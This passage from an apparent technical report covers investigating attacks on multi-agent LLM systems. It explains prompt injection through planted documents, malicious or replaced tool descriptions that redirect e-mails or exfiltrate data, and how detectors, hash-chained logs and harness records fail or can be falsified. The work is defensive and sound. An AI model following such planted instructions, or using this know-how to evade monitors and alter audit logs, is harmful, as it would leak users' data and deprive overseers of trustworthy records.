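18/20 − 1/20 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.58 to 0.93, because there were so few replays, but it leaves little doubt that D7 made a large difference. The unchanged replays are essential because without them, the test by Yun and colleagues would have seemed to show an effect.

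Something else in the context probably contained the account number used in the single payment without D7, because a model is very unlikely to guess an account number.

The effect of 0.85 is a difference in probability, not D7's share of the blame. The investigator may also want to know the probability that this particular payment would have gone elsewhere without D7. If D7 never prevents a payment to the false account, that probability is 0.85/0.90, or about 94%.

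The result also depends on what the investigator puts in D7's place. If D7 were the only document with an account number, removing it would leave the agents unable to pay anyone, which would show only that a payment needs an account number. Replacing the false number with the real one would keep the task possible and isolate the effect of the false number.

In a multi-agent system, the replay must also start early enough to include the agent that read the document. The planner never read D7, so replaying only its step with the original report from E4 would produce the same payment order whether or not D7 was in the collection. The investigator has to rerun the research agent first, then pass its new report to the planner and the planner's new order to the payment agent.

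When NeuroTaint finds no trace of a source in a call, as when a notice changes which tool the agent uses, it has a language model predict whether the agent would still make the call without that source, rather than running replays. The model receives the original history and a copy in which a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. This takes about 457 tokens, far fewer than 40 replays would use.

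Cai, Wen and colleagues report that these predictions caught 37 of 40 such cases. But the scenarios' designers decided in advance which source was supposed to influence which call, and the score measures agreement with that design. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's overall recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute this at least partly to the stronger agent stopping some attacks before they reached a sensitive call. Those runs were still labeled positive, so the labels are a poor guide to what influenced the agent in a given run. An investigator could use the predictions to choose which sources to test, then base the finding on actual replays.

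### When two documents each suffice

The outsider could also plant a second document, D8, with the same false account number. Suppose either document alone is enough to divert the payment, and the agents always pay Norden when neither is present.

| Documents in the context | Share of payments to the false account |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| D7 only | 1 |
| D8 only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The original run contained both documents. Removing either one leaves the share at 1, so each has an estimated effect of zero. Similarly, when two research agents report the same requirement, neither seems to matter. NeuroTaint has the same weakness because it tests one source at a time. Its rules allow for two sources that are needed together, but if either one is enough, the model should predict in each test that the call would still happen. NeuroTaint would still detect the influence here by matching the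 account number exactly, but it could miss an influence that left no text in the call.

The problem is likely in practice, because attackers have good reason to plant several copies. PoisonedRAG used five per question in its tests.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a more sensible answer. It adds the documents one at a time, notes how much each raises the outcome, and averages over every possible order. If D7 comes first, it raises the share from 0 to 1 and D8 adds nothing. If D8 comes first, D7 adds nothing. The value for D7 is therefore

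½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½,

and D8 also gets one half.

To calculate these values exactly, the investigator has to run a separate set of replays for every combination of documents, and n documents have 2ⁿ combinations.

| Documents | Combinations | Replays at 20 per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 32 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

Each replay of the payment run involves at least three agents, so ten documents would require over 60,000 model calls. An investigator can estimate the values from a random sample of document orderings, which requires fewer calls when there are many documents but adds sampling error.

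The Shapley values also don't show whether the firm has to delete one document or both. Suppose instead that D7 contains the false account number, D8 says that Norden has changed banks, and the agents pay the false account only if they read both. Each document again gets a value of one half, but deleting either one would stop the false payments. If each document is enough on its own to cause them, the firm has to delete both. The table of outcomes distinguishes the two cases, so the investigator's report should include it along with the values.

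An attacker could also exploit the division by planting many copies. If any one of ten planted copies would suffice, each gets a value of one tenth, and a rule to investigate only documents above 0.2 would miss all of them. Grouping documents that contain the same account number before the test prevents this and also reduces the number of combinations.

A smaller plan is to test the run with no documents, with all of them, with each one alone, and with each one left out. For ten documents this makes 22 conditions and 440 replays. Testing a document alone shows whether it is enough to cause the outcome, and leaving it out shows whether the outcome depended on it. This plan would find D7 and D8 in both examples if the other eight documents had no influence. It could miss more complicated arrangements, such as two pairs of documents where either pair can cause the outcome but no single document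 can.

### AttriGuard's test before each tool call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterfactual test to stop attacks while the agent is running. It rewrites outside content, rather than removing it, to weaken anything that sounds like a command, then checks whether the agent would still make the same call.

Before each tool call, AttriGuard takes these steps:

1. A language model rewrites everything the agent has received from its tools. It turns structured data into plain sentences and instructions into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
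2. The agent repeats its current step with the rewritten text, while its earlier actions stay as they were. If the replay were free to choose those again, small differences would add up and look like the effect of an attack.
3. AttriGuard looks for the proposed call in the replay. If the same tool appears with different arguments, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
4. If the call doesn't survive, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

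The original agent keeps working with the unaltered text, because rewriting can lose details that a tool needs. When He and colleagues made the agent act on the rewritten text instead, it completed 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% when it used the unaltered text.

AttriGuard was tested on 882 attack cases from AgentDojo. For each model, the table gives the results for the most successful of four standard attacks.

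| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AttriGuard | Average time, no defence | Average time, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 0% | 11 s | 32 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 14 s | 41 s |

The times come from one of the four attacks. Without an attack, AttriGuard lowered the share of tasks that Llama completed from 60% to 54% but raised Gemini's from 58% to 67%. Long tasks are a weakness because every legitimate call has to pass its own test. On the travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 calls, Llama's success rate fell by roughly 20%.

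He and colleagues also let an automated attacker revise its text up to 200 times per case, given a description of the defence and feedback on what it had blocked. Against AttriGuard, the attacker succeeded in 6.6% of 61 sampled cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Against the other defences tested this way, it succeeded in 25% to 82%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't help it against AttriGuard with Gemini. All of its successes involved getting the agent to visit a certain website. A hint that the site had more information was enough, because the visit could pass as part of the user's task.

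That weakness is central to the payment run because AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts. It might turn D7 into "The text states that Norden's account number is" followed by the false number, and the agent would then pay the same account in the replay. The payment would pass the test even though D7 was decisive, because AttriGuard tests whether a call depends on commands in outside text, not on facts in it.

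He and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They left 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases out of their test, either because the attack involved no tool call or because the user had authorised the outside content to determine the harmful action. They note that causal attribution can't verify whether such content is authentic. AttriGuard has a better chance in the original Norden run, where D7 says that copies must go to the archive, because rewriting would turn that requirement into a claim about copies. But AttriGuard would have to treat the research agent's report as outside content, since the planner never received D7 itself.

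The two-document problem affects AttriGuard less than it affects a test that removes one document at a time. AttriGuard rewrites all outside content at once, so a second copy of a command can't trigger the call while only the first is weakened. But a blocked call doesn't reveal which document contained the command, so an investigator would still have to test the documents separately.

### What has to stay the same in a replay

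A replay can isolate the effect of D7 only if nothing else has changed, so the investigator needs the same version of each agent's model. If the firm has switched to a newer model that compares account numbers more carefully, the payment might not recur even with D7 present, and the investigator would learn little about the model that made the original payment.

Even the same model can give different outputs between runs. He and colleagues occasionally saw this after they turned off random token sampling where they could and fixed the remaining settings. They think it happens mainly because providers send requests to different machines or configurations. The example therefore compares two groups of 20 replays rather than two single replays.

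A replay must also use the same context as the original run. Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter requires the identity of each document, where the software split it, and the exact text that the model received. Replaying the payment run also requires each agent's standing instructions and any notes it had read. If the research agent received only the second page of D7, a replay with the whole document would test a different input.

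Finally, the replay needs the original tool results, which the operator must have stored. A new search could return different documents, particularly if the firm has already deleted D7. The payment tool must be a simulation that records the order without sending money. If a replayed agent makes a call that the original agent never made, that call has no stored result. AttriGuard largely avoids this problem because it compares only the next call. An investigator who replays the whole payment run has to simulate the missing result and should report that part of the replay as simulated.

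## Detecting tool redirection

An investigator who replays a run with stored tool results assumes that each tool did what the log records, which may be false if a call was redirected. In another variant of the Norden run, an outsider has replaced the firm's mail tool, send_email, with one of the same name. The search returns only genuine invoices, the planner correctly tells the mail agent to send the total to finance, and the mail agent calls send_email with the right address and text. The tool delivers the message to finance and reports success, but it also sends a copy to archive@norden-billing.example.

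This run would look normal in the original log format. The log would contain one e-mail, to the address the user gave, because the outsider's server sends the copy without a separate tool call. An investigator can see the replacement only if the operator also recorded facts about the tool itself.

| Recorded fact | Tool the firm approved | Tool in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Name | send_email | send_email |
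| Server that runs it | mail.firm.example | mail-tools.example |
| Fingerprint of its definition | 7c1e… | e90b… |
| Recipient in the call | finance@firm.example | finance@firm.example |
| Result returned to the agent | Sent | Sent |

Replacement is one of four forms of tool redirection, which leave different traces.

| Form | Sign in the log | Record an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses a malicious tool over the right one. | The call goes to an unapproved tool, although an approved one could do the job. | The list of tools offered to the agent |
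| A tool of the same name replaces the right one. | The name is familiar, but the server or definition has changed. | The server's identity, the definition and the time of each change |
| The right tool receives a wrong target. | An argument differs from the order and may match text in another tool's description. | The descriptions of all tools in the agent's context |
| The agent adds an extra call. | A call that the task didn't need receives data from the request or from other calls. | Every call, with its arguments and results |

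### A description written to win

An agent with access to hundreds of tools usually chooses a tool in two steps. Search software retrieves the few tools whose descriptions best match the task, and the model picks one of them. An attacker who publishes a malicious tool has to get it retrieved and then picked.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that uses a two-part tool description, much like the two-part planted passages in PoisonedRAG. The first part is meant to make the search software retrieve the tool. To write it, the attacker gives a language model invented user requests and has it describe a tool that would serve all of them. The attacker then optimises the second part against a stand-in model choosing among several tools. The attacker never sees the real requests, the other tools, the search software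 or the target model.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool in 96.43% of attempts on MetaTool, a tool-selection benchmark. The rate may be lower with current models. One of the defences tested looks for stretches of text to which a language model assigns low probability. With its threshold set to flag fewer than 1% of benign descriptions, it missed 85.71% of the malicious ones from the version of the attack that uses only a language model to write them. Those descriptions probably read like ordinary documentation.

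An unfamiliar tool in the log doesn't prove an attack, since the firm may have two legitimate mail tools. The investigator needs the list of approved tools and the candidates that the search software returned for this task. If the approved mail tool was among the candidates, the model passed it over; otherwise, the search software had excluded it before the model chose.

### A replacement with the same name

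WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent, and the site can change them while the agent is working. Web pages also load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker controls one of these scripts and can use it to alter the list of tools.

Two of the attacks reuse a legitimate tool's name. In one, the script removes the tool during the session and registers a malicious one in its place. In the other, the script registers the name before the website does, and the agent receives only the first tool registered. Two other attacks leave the legitimate tools unchanged and add a malicious one, described as a tool the agent must always call before some normal step. The table averages the results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash over four tasks, from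 searching for articles to updating a driver.

| Attack | Agent called the malicious tool and sent it data | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the tool during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Register the name first | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with an instruction in its description | 59% | 81% |
| Add a tool with the instruction in a 1,203-word description | 36% | 85% |

The failed tasks would alert many users that a tool had been replaced, but Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to how they built the malicious tools. A malicious tool that returned a valid answer, like the false mail tool in the Norden variant, could let the task finish normally.

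The timing of a replacement also matters. In a separate test, replacing the tool before the agent started worked every time, but it never worked at three later points: after the agent had fetched its list of tools, just before its first call, and after that call. Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement has to precede the first call, which doesn't quite fit their results because two of the three points at which it failed also precede that call. In the main test, the replacement came after a trigger during the task and usually succeeded. The exact boundary is therefore unclear, and an investigator should compare the time of the replacement with both the time the agent loaded its tools and the time of each call.

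Instructions in descriptions lost their effect more gradually. The attack with the short description succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive data entered the agent's context, in 62% when it appeared afterwards, and in 28% when it appeared immediately before the final action.

### A wrong address from a tool nobody called

Suppose the firm's real mail tool is in place, but someone has installed a currency converter whose description says that finance has moved and that messages for finance must go to the archive address. The mail agent reads this description along with all the others and puts the archive address in its call to send_email. It never calls the converter, so the converter doesn't appear in a log of tool calls. *Think Twice Before You Act* also warns that a poisoned tool description can steer an agent that never chooses that tool.

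The planner's order contains the finance address and the call contains the archive address, so the mismatch is easy to find. Its origin is harder to find if the operator didn't save the tool descriptions, because the archive address would then seem to come from the model.

Source labels can also be wrong here. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses CaMeL, a security design in which a trusted planner writes the agent's plan and every fixed value in the plan is labelled as coming from the user. If the planner has read a poisoned tool description, the attacker's address enters the plan with the user's label. A rule that recipients must come from the user would then allow an e-mail to the attacker.

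### An extra call before or after the right one

In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that adds a tool call after the agent has finished its work. The attacker runs a tool server that the user has enabled. One of the server's tool descriptions tells the agent that a logging policy requires it to record its outputs with a tool called save_logs before replying, and that it may not skip this step. The agent then sends save_logs the user's request, the name of the last server it used, that server's answer and its own reply.

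Hu and colleagues tested four models on 555 requests across five servers. Of the 20 combinations of model and server, 18 produced valid tool calls. In these 18, the extra call occurred in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and when it did, 76.55% to 95.64% of the four fields were accurate. Task completion changed by at most 6.63 percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations, so an operator who only checks whether the task succeeded would usually miss the extra call. In the other two, GPT-5 on GitHub and GPT-5 on Mapbox, completion fell by 21.5 and 18.4 points.

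The wording of the description had a large effect on the success rate. With GPT-4o on GitHub, the best description containing only an order to use save_logs succeeded in 12.4% of runs. Adding instructions on when to make the call, a reason for it and a warning not to omit it raised the best rate to 66.8%.

A malicious tool can also get the agent to call it before the tool it targets. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, call this family of attacks "cross-tool harvesting and polluting". Their example uses a legitimate YouTube search tool that takes the search words and the number of results as one comma-separated list. The malicious tool is presented as a way to prepare this list, so the agent calls it first. It can then harvest the request by sending it to the attacker's server, or pollute the search by changing the words. For example, when a request mentions a certain presidential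 candidate, the server returns a search for that candidate's scandals. The agent passes the altered words to the YouTube tool, and the user receives genuine videos about a subject the attacker chose.

The team wrote a program called Chord to test how many legitimate tools are open to such attacks. For each target, Chord generates a malicious companion tool, gives both to a test agent and sets a suitable task. The team ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two software kits for building agents. Chord could insert a malicious tool into the workflow of at least 75% of them. It could harvest data from 72% of those and pollute the information of 68%, each roughly half of all 66.

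In both attacks, the order of the calls is a clue. In *Log-To-Leak*, save_logs comes after the last call that the task needed. In the YouTube attack, an unfamiliar tool appears just before a familiar one, and the search words in the next call no longer match the user's request. But flagging every unexpected call would produce many false alarms, because honest agents also convert formats, check results and write logs. A more informative test is whether the extra call was necessary and whether it received data from another server.

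### Fingerprinting the tools

The simplest defence is to compare the set O of tools offered in a run with the set A of tools the firm approved. Any tool in O \ A was offered without approval. In the Norden variant, comparing names finds nothing because both sets are {search, send_email}, so the comparison needs to use something that identifies the tool itself.

The operator can do this with a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function computes from the tool's server identity, name, description, argument list and other declared properties. Changing even one character changes the code, and with a good hash function an attacker can't feasibly write a different definition with the same code. The operator saves the code when someone approves the tool and recalculates it before every call. In the Norden variant, the approved pair is (send_email, 7c1e…) and the offered pair is (send_email, e90b…),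 so O \ A now contains the false mail tool.

The fingerprint has to cover everything the model receives. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a malicious tool called audit_logger had only one suspicious property, a flag that declared it read-only. The three models still called it in 87% of runs on average. The harmless comparison tool had a different name, so the name "audit_logger" may explain some of this effect.

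The check also has to happen at the time of the call, because a scan before the session would miss a tool replaced halfway through a task. Shi and colleagues note that a server using the Model Context Protocol can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for the protocol, a scanner called MCP-Scan looks for rug pulls and poisoned descriptions before the tools run. Narayan and colleagues describe MCPShield, which uses records of past runs to detect changes in a server's behaviour, including its tool definitions.

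Lee and colleagues tested a related defence against both attacks that reuse a tool's name. It ties each name to the source that registered it and rejects any later tool with the same name from a different source. The attacks' success rate fell to zero. As described, however, the rule accepts whoever registers a name first, and in one of the attacks that is the attacker. A working version would also need a way to identify the right source.

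A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that a tool is safe. If the description was malicious when the firm approved it, the fingerprint will match in every run. The publisher could also change the program behind an accurate description without changing the fingerprint. A mismatch may come from a legitimate update, so someone has to read the old and new definitions. They can do that only if the operator saved the full text as well as the fingerprint.

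Automatic detectors are not yet good at judging tool descriptions. One detector tested by Hu and colleagues flagged 91 of 100 descriptions that contained their attack, but also 136 of 159 benign ones. Benign descriptions often specify when and how an agent should call a tool, so they look like instructions. Another detector, DataSentinel, flagged none of the 100 malicious descriptions.

### Following the data to its destination

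An approved tool can send data to the wrong place. In the Norden variant, the investigator should treat the server at mail-tools.example as a separate destination, because it received the total no matter which recipient the call specified. If the false tool ran on the firm's computer, the operating system's log might also show the connection that carried the second copy. If it ran on the outsider's server, neither of the firm's logs would show what happened to the data after it arrived there.

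An agent can call a malicious tool without leaking data. Lee and colleagues' second defence limits which arguments a tool from another company can receive. With their defences on, the agents still called the target tool in most attack attempts, but no data reached the attacker. An investigator should therefore report separately whether the agent was misled and whether data leaked, and should base the second finding on what the software transmitted.

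### MindGuard's attribution to a description

String matching can link an address in a tool call to the tool description that contained it, but it can't link an extra call to a description if the call's arguments contain none of the description's words. MindGuard looks for that link in the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model produces the next one.

When the model writes a tool call, MindGuard divides the context into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results. It removes tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then squares and adds up the remaining attention scores between each part of the context and the call. The result, w, is the weight of an edge in a graph. MindGuard calculates separate weights for the choice of tool and for the arguments. For each tool s that the agent did not call, it then computes

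ratio(s) = w(s) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool)).

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, MindGuard raises an alarm and names s as the source. Suppose that, for the recipient of the misdirected e-mail, the currency converter has a weight of 0.6, the user's request 0.2 and the mail tool 0.3. The ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, so MindGuard would name the converter at a threshold of 0.9. In a clean run, the converter might have a weight of 0.05 and the other two 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a ratio of about 0.06.

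Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard with five open models on MCPTox, a collection of attacks through tool descriptions. Average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless calls across all thresholds, was between 94% and 99% when the harmless calls came from clean contexts. It was between 81.6% and 98.1% when they came from contexts with a poisoned description that had not changed the agent's call. Of the attacks it detected, MindGuard attributed 95.5% to 100% to the right tool, depending on the model.

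With Qwen3-8B and a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 91.2% of 68 attacks and raised no false alarms on 479 clean calls. By the 3/n rule, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

MindGuard needs the model's attention scores, which a firm that uses a model through an API normally can't access. An investigator with an open model and the exact original context could recompute them. Attention is only a sign of influence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not test an attacker who tries to keep attention low. The investigator would still have to replay the call without the converter's description to establish that the description changed the address.

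The tests also leave out calls to the poisoned tool itself, on the assumption that ordinary permission checks would stop them. MindGuard therefore suits the converter case but not the false mail tool, which the agent calls directly. Narayan and colleagues add that its published evaluation contains no multi-step attacks.

### Why the calling agent is often the wrong finding

In the Norden variant with the false mail tool, an investigator could truthfully report that the mail agent sent the firm's data to the outsider, but the firm might then make the wrong repair by replacing the agent. The agent chose the right tool by name, supplied the right address and had no sign that anything was wrong, so a new agent would call the same tool.

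The facts about the tool suggest better places to look.

| Evidence | Likely place of the fault |
|---|---|
| The definition was already malicious when the firm approved it. | The publisher, and whoever approved the tool |
| The definition changed after approval. | The publisher or the server's operator, and the software that accepted the change |
| Another script registered the same name. | The script's supplier, the website that loaded it, and the software that let it take the name |
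| The definition is unchanged, but the server now copies data. | The server's operator, or someone who broke into the server |
| The tool is sound, and the wrong address appears nowhere in the agent's context. | The agent's model |

In Lee and colleagues' comparison of model generations, replacing a tool by registering its name first succeeded in every run with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the three newer models, so the choice of model is a poor explanation for that attack's success. The model does matter when instructions are hidden in a tool's description. The short description worked in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4 but in 38% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the 1,203-word description never worked on Claude. A firm investigating this second kind of attack would have good reason to examine its agent's model as well as the tool.

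Li and colleagues point out that an honest developer can introduce malicious code by accident, for example through a third-party component, so the publisher isn't necessarily the attacker. The fingerprint identifies the definition the agent received, and the server's identity shows who offered it, but the investigator needs evidence from outside the run to learn who wrote the malicious part. Most execution logs also omit the name of the person who approved the tool, so the firm has to keep a record of approvals.

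### An agent that ignored a warning

The argument is harder to make for an agent that received a warning. Suppose the mail agent's standing instructions restrict it to the mail tool at mail.firm.example, and it calls the false tool anyway. The investigator must first check whether the agent could have followed this rule. Under the Model Context Protocol, the model typically receives a tool's name, arguments and description. If the server's address was not in the agent's context, only the surrounding software could have checked it against the rule, and the fault lies with whoever left that check to the agent.

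In a clearer case, the mail agent is instructed never to pass data to a tool that the user's task doesn't need. It sends the total to finance and then, following another tool's description, sends the whole exchange to save_logs. The agent had all the information it needed to obey the rule and still broke it, so the finding should name the agent. Omitting the agent because the attacker wrote the description would hide a weakness that another attacker could use.

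But the agent is still only part of the explanation. It probably would not have called save_logs without the malicious description, and the software could have refused the call whatever the agent wrote. The warning may also have been a weak safeguard. None of these studies tested a specific warning about a malicious tool, but Hu and colleagues tried a related measure called prompt sandwiching, which repeats the original instructions after the untrusted text. With GPT-4o on GitHub, the attack succeeded in 59.58% of runs with the reminder and 62.64% without it. A more specific warning to a newer model might work better. But if the firm's warned agent still made the call in half of the replays, the decision to rely on a warning alone would deserve as much attention as the agent's failure to follow it.

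A useful finding for this run would identify the mail agent that sent the data against its instructions, the tool description containing the instruction to send it, the description's publisher, the person who approved the server, and the software that allowed the call. A retrained or replacement mail agent might not follow such descriptions, but every other agent could still use the tool until someone removed it.

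## What an audit trail must record, and how it is protected

An audit trail is an execution log that is complete enough, and well enough protected, to serve as evidence. The Norden log lists only who acted and what happened, so an investigator would need other records to identify who published a tool description or who approved its server.

### From questions to fields

An operator can choose which fields to record by starting with the questions an investigator will ask. The last column lists the entries in the original Norden log that become hard to attribute when a record is missing.

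| Question | Record | Effect on the Norden log if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and in which version? | The agent's identity, model version and standing instructions | E2 and E4 to E7 have no author, and a replay may use the wrong model. |
| Who gave the agent its task? | The delegating agent and the text of the order | At E6 and E7, the mail agent seems to have acted on its own. |
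| Which earlier event led to this one? | The identifier of the parent event | If several runs overlap, E5 to E7 could belong to another user's request. |
| What did the tool return? | The full result | At E4, the research agent seems to have invented the archive address. |
| Which tools did the model have? | The tool list, with descriptions and fingerprints | At E7, a tool description remains a possible source of the address. |
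| Which document did the search return? | The document's identifier and version | Nobody can connect the text at E3 to a particular upload. |
| Did anyone approve the action? | The approver, the time and the exact arguments | Finance might have approved the copies at E7. |
| What happened outside the agents? | Events from the mail server and the operating system | At E6 and E7, the log shows only that the tool reported success. |

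The log needs to record each entry's parent event when the planner handles many requests at once. If it handles 30, their entries mix, and E7 could follow from any earlier instruction to the mail agent. In a log of seven entries, the sequence alone makes the parent obvious.

An audit trail must record more about an approval than a "yes". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each external e-mail in advance, and records these approvals on a separate authorisation server. For one e-mail, the agent's log contains a confirmation from a user's account in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval, so the e-mail broke the policy. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it is evidence only that the interface registered one, and neither record shows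 what the user understood.

For another e-mail in the same example, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Zhao treats this case as undecidable because an approval may have existed even though the surviving records don't contain one.

Recording a call's arguments is as important as recording its approval. A draft on authorising agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum audit fields. According to Zhao, these include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. With only those fields, E6 and E7 would look the same, since both are calls to the e-mail tool by the mail agent.

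A log should also record the call a model proposed separately from what the software did with it. In *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), the model only proposes actions, and the surrounding application decides whether to run them. If the log combined the two steps in one entry, an investigator couldn't distinguish an e-mail the software blocked from one it sent.

### One account for three agents

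Suppose the three Norden agents share a service account (an account for software rather than a person). Both e-mails appear under this account in the mail server's log. If the agents' own log is intact, an investigator can still attribute them to the mail agent. If E7 is missing from the agents' log, the investigator can find the extra e-mail in the mail server's log, but any of the three agents could have sent it.

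Zhao describes a similar gap, in which the mail server shows four e-mails from the agent's account but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The firm can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving each agent its own account and recording which user it was acting for. Separate accounts would also let the firm suspend one agent without stopping the other two.

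### Formats that connect the records

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, start from six questions: where a risk entered, how it changed, whether it persisted, whether it reached other agents, why it triggered an action and what harm it caused. To answer them, they propose Agent-BOM, named after the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. It represents a system as

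B = (A, V, E, α),

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges between nodes, and α a function that attaches security attributes to nodes and edges. Some nodes represent things that exist before a run, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Others represent what happens during it, such as inputs, goals, decisions and actions.

In the Norden run, E5 would become several nodes. One would contain the planner's context, including the user's request and the research agent's report, and others would contain the planner's decision and order. An edge would record the delegation to the mail agent. D7 would have an attribute marking its source as untrusted, and the decision would have one recording its basis. An auditor would start from a suspicious node, trace its origin and effects, and check the attributes along the path.

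Li and colleagues used Agent-BOM to reconstruct four attack scenarios. In one, an attacker alters a planner's message before another agent receives it. Agent-BOM reveals the change because it contains both the planner's original task and the message that arrived. A log that stores each message only once would not show the change, so the sender's and receiver's copies should be separate records.

The four case studies don't provide error rates, and they assume that nobody can tamper with the recording software. If that software omits a memory write or a message, the graph has a gap, and an audit may recover only part of the attack's path.

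PROV is an older and more general format, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a standard in 2013. It has three basic types: entities, such as documents; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, which are responsible for activities. A PROV agent can be a person or a firm as well as a program. In the Norden run, D7 and the report are entities, the search and the writing of the report are activities, and the research agent acts on behalf of the planner. PROV has standard relations for these links, so different programs can exchange the graph. It has no built-in types for a model's context, a tool description or an approval, so developers have to add them.

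OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. It divides a run into spans, each covering one operation. A span can name its parent span, which supplies the parent event. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model, the agent and the tool. The 2025 editions of these conventions were still under development, and they made recording the text of prompts and answers optional because it can be long and sensitive. A firm that kept only the basic fields might therefore have the path of the Norden run but not the archive address. Operators also often keep only a sample of their traces, which may be enough to find slow software but can leave an investigator with no record of the attack.

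Li and colleagues judge that tracing and general provenance formats each give partial answers to all six of their questions. They are assessing alternatives to their own approach, but their judgment fits the Norden case, where a standard format can connect the records but can't supply text that nobody saved.

### A hash chain worked by hand

Someone who can edit a log can remove evidence from it. A hash chain makes many such edits detectable, because each entry's hash covers both the new event and the previous hash:

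hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the event and H is a hash function. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate computer, also includes a sequence number.

In this example, each Norden entry has an arbitrary code, and H returns the last three digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (code). The previous hash for the first entry is 1.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
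| E1 | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 019 |
| E2 | 25 | 7 × 19 + 25 = 158 | 158 |
| E3 | 36 | 7 × 158 + 36 = 1,142 | 142 |
| E4 | 44 | 7 × 142 + 44 = 1,038 | 038 |
| E5 | 58 | 7 × 38 + 58 = 324 | 324 |
| E6 | 63 | 7 × 324 + 63 = 2,331 | 331 |
| E7 | 72 | 7 × 331 + 72 = 2,389 | 389 |

Suppose someone deletes the order for the copies from E5, which changes its code to 50. The hash should now be 7 × 38 + 50 = 316, but the log still has 324, so a check reveals the change. If the editor also replaces 324 with 316, the hash in E6 no longer matches. With this toy function, anyone could find another code that gives the same hash. With a real function such as SHA-256, finding one isn't feasible.

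However, the editor can recalculate every hash after the change. E6's hash then becomes 275 and E7's becomes 997, and the chain verifies again. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 389, elsewhere would notice. Deleting E7 is even easier because it requires no recalculation: the chain from E1 to E6 is already valid and ends at 331.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of the latest hash |
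|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete one entry in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Edit an entry and recalculate all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| Remove the latest entries | Missed | Detected, if the copy was made after them |
| Write a false entry during the run | Missed | Missed |
| Never record an event | Missed | Missed |

If the firm sends its latest hash to an outside party once an hour, an attacker with full access could still remove up to an hour of entries unnoticed. Digital signatures can stop an editor who doesn't have the signing key, but not an operator who does. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others must still trust the operator if the log is kept in the operator's own systems, and proposes anchoring hashes in a blockchain that someone else runs. A timestamping service or write-once storage can serve the same purpose.

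These methods are older than language models. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect entries written before an attacker takes over the computer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines similar methods with blockchain anchoring. It protects the events that reach the recorder, but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event does.

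### A record from another source

In most agent systems, the program that runs the agent, called the harness, also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent's harness a hash chain and then made it falsify the log in 28 runs. The harness omitted a model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in the other 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

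The team also kept an independent record, outside the harness, of its exchanges with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing this record with the harness's own log exposed all 28 falsifications. An event that appears only in the outside record points to an omission, and one that appears only in the log points to a fabrication.

In a later test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparing logs with the outside record before collecting any logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, a language model that read the logs without the outside record was much less effective, flagging 49% of altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones.

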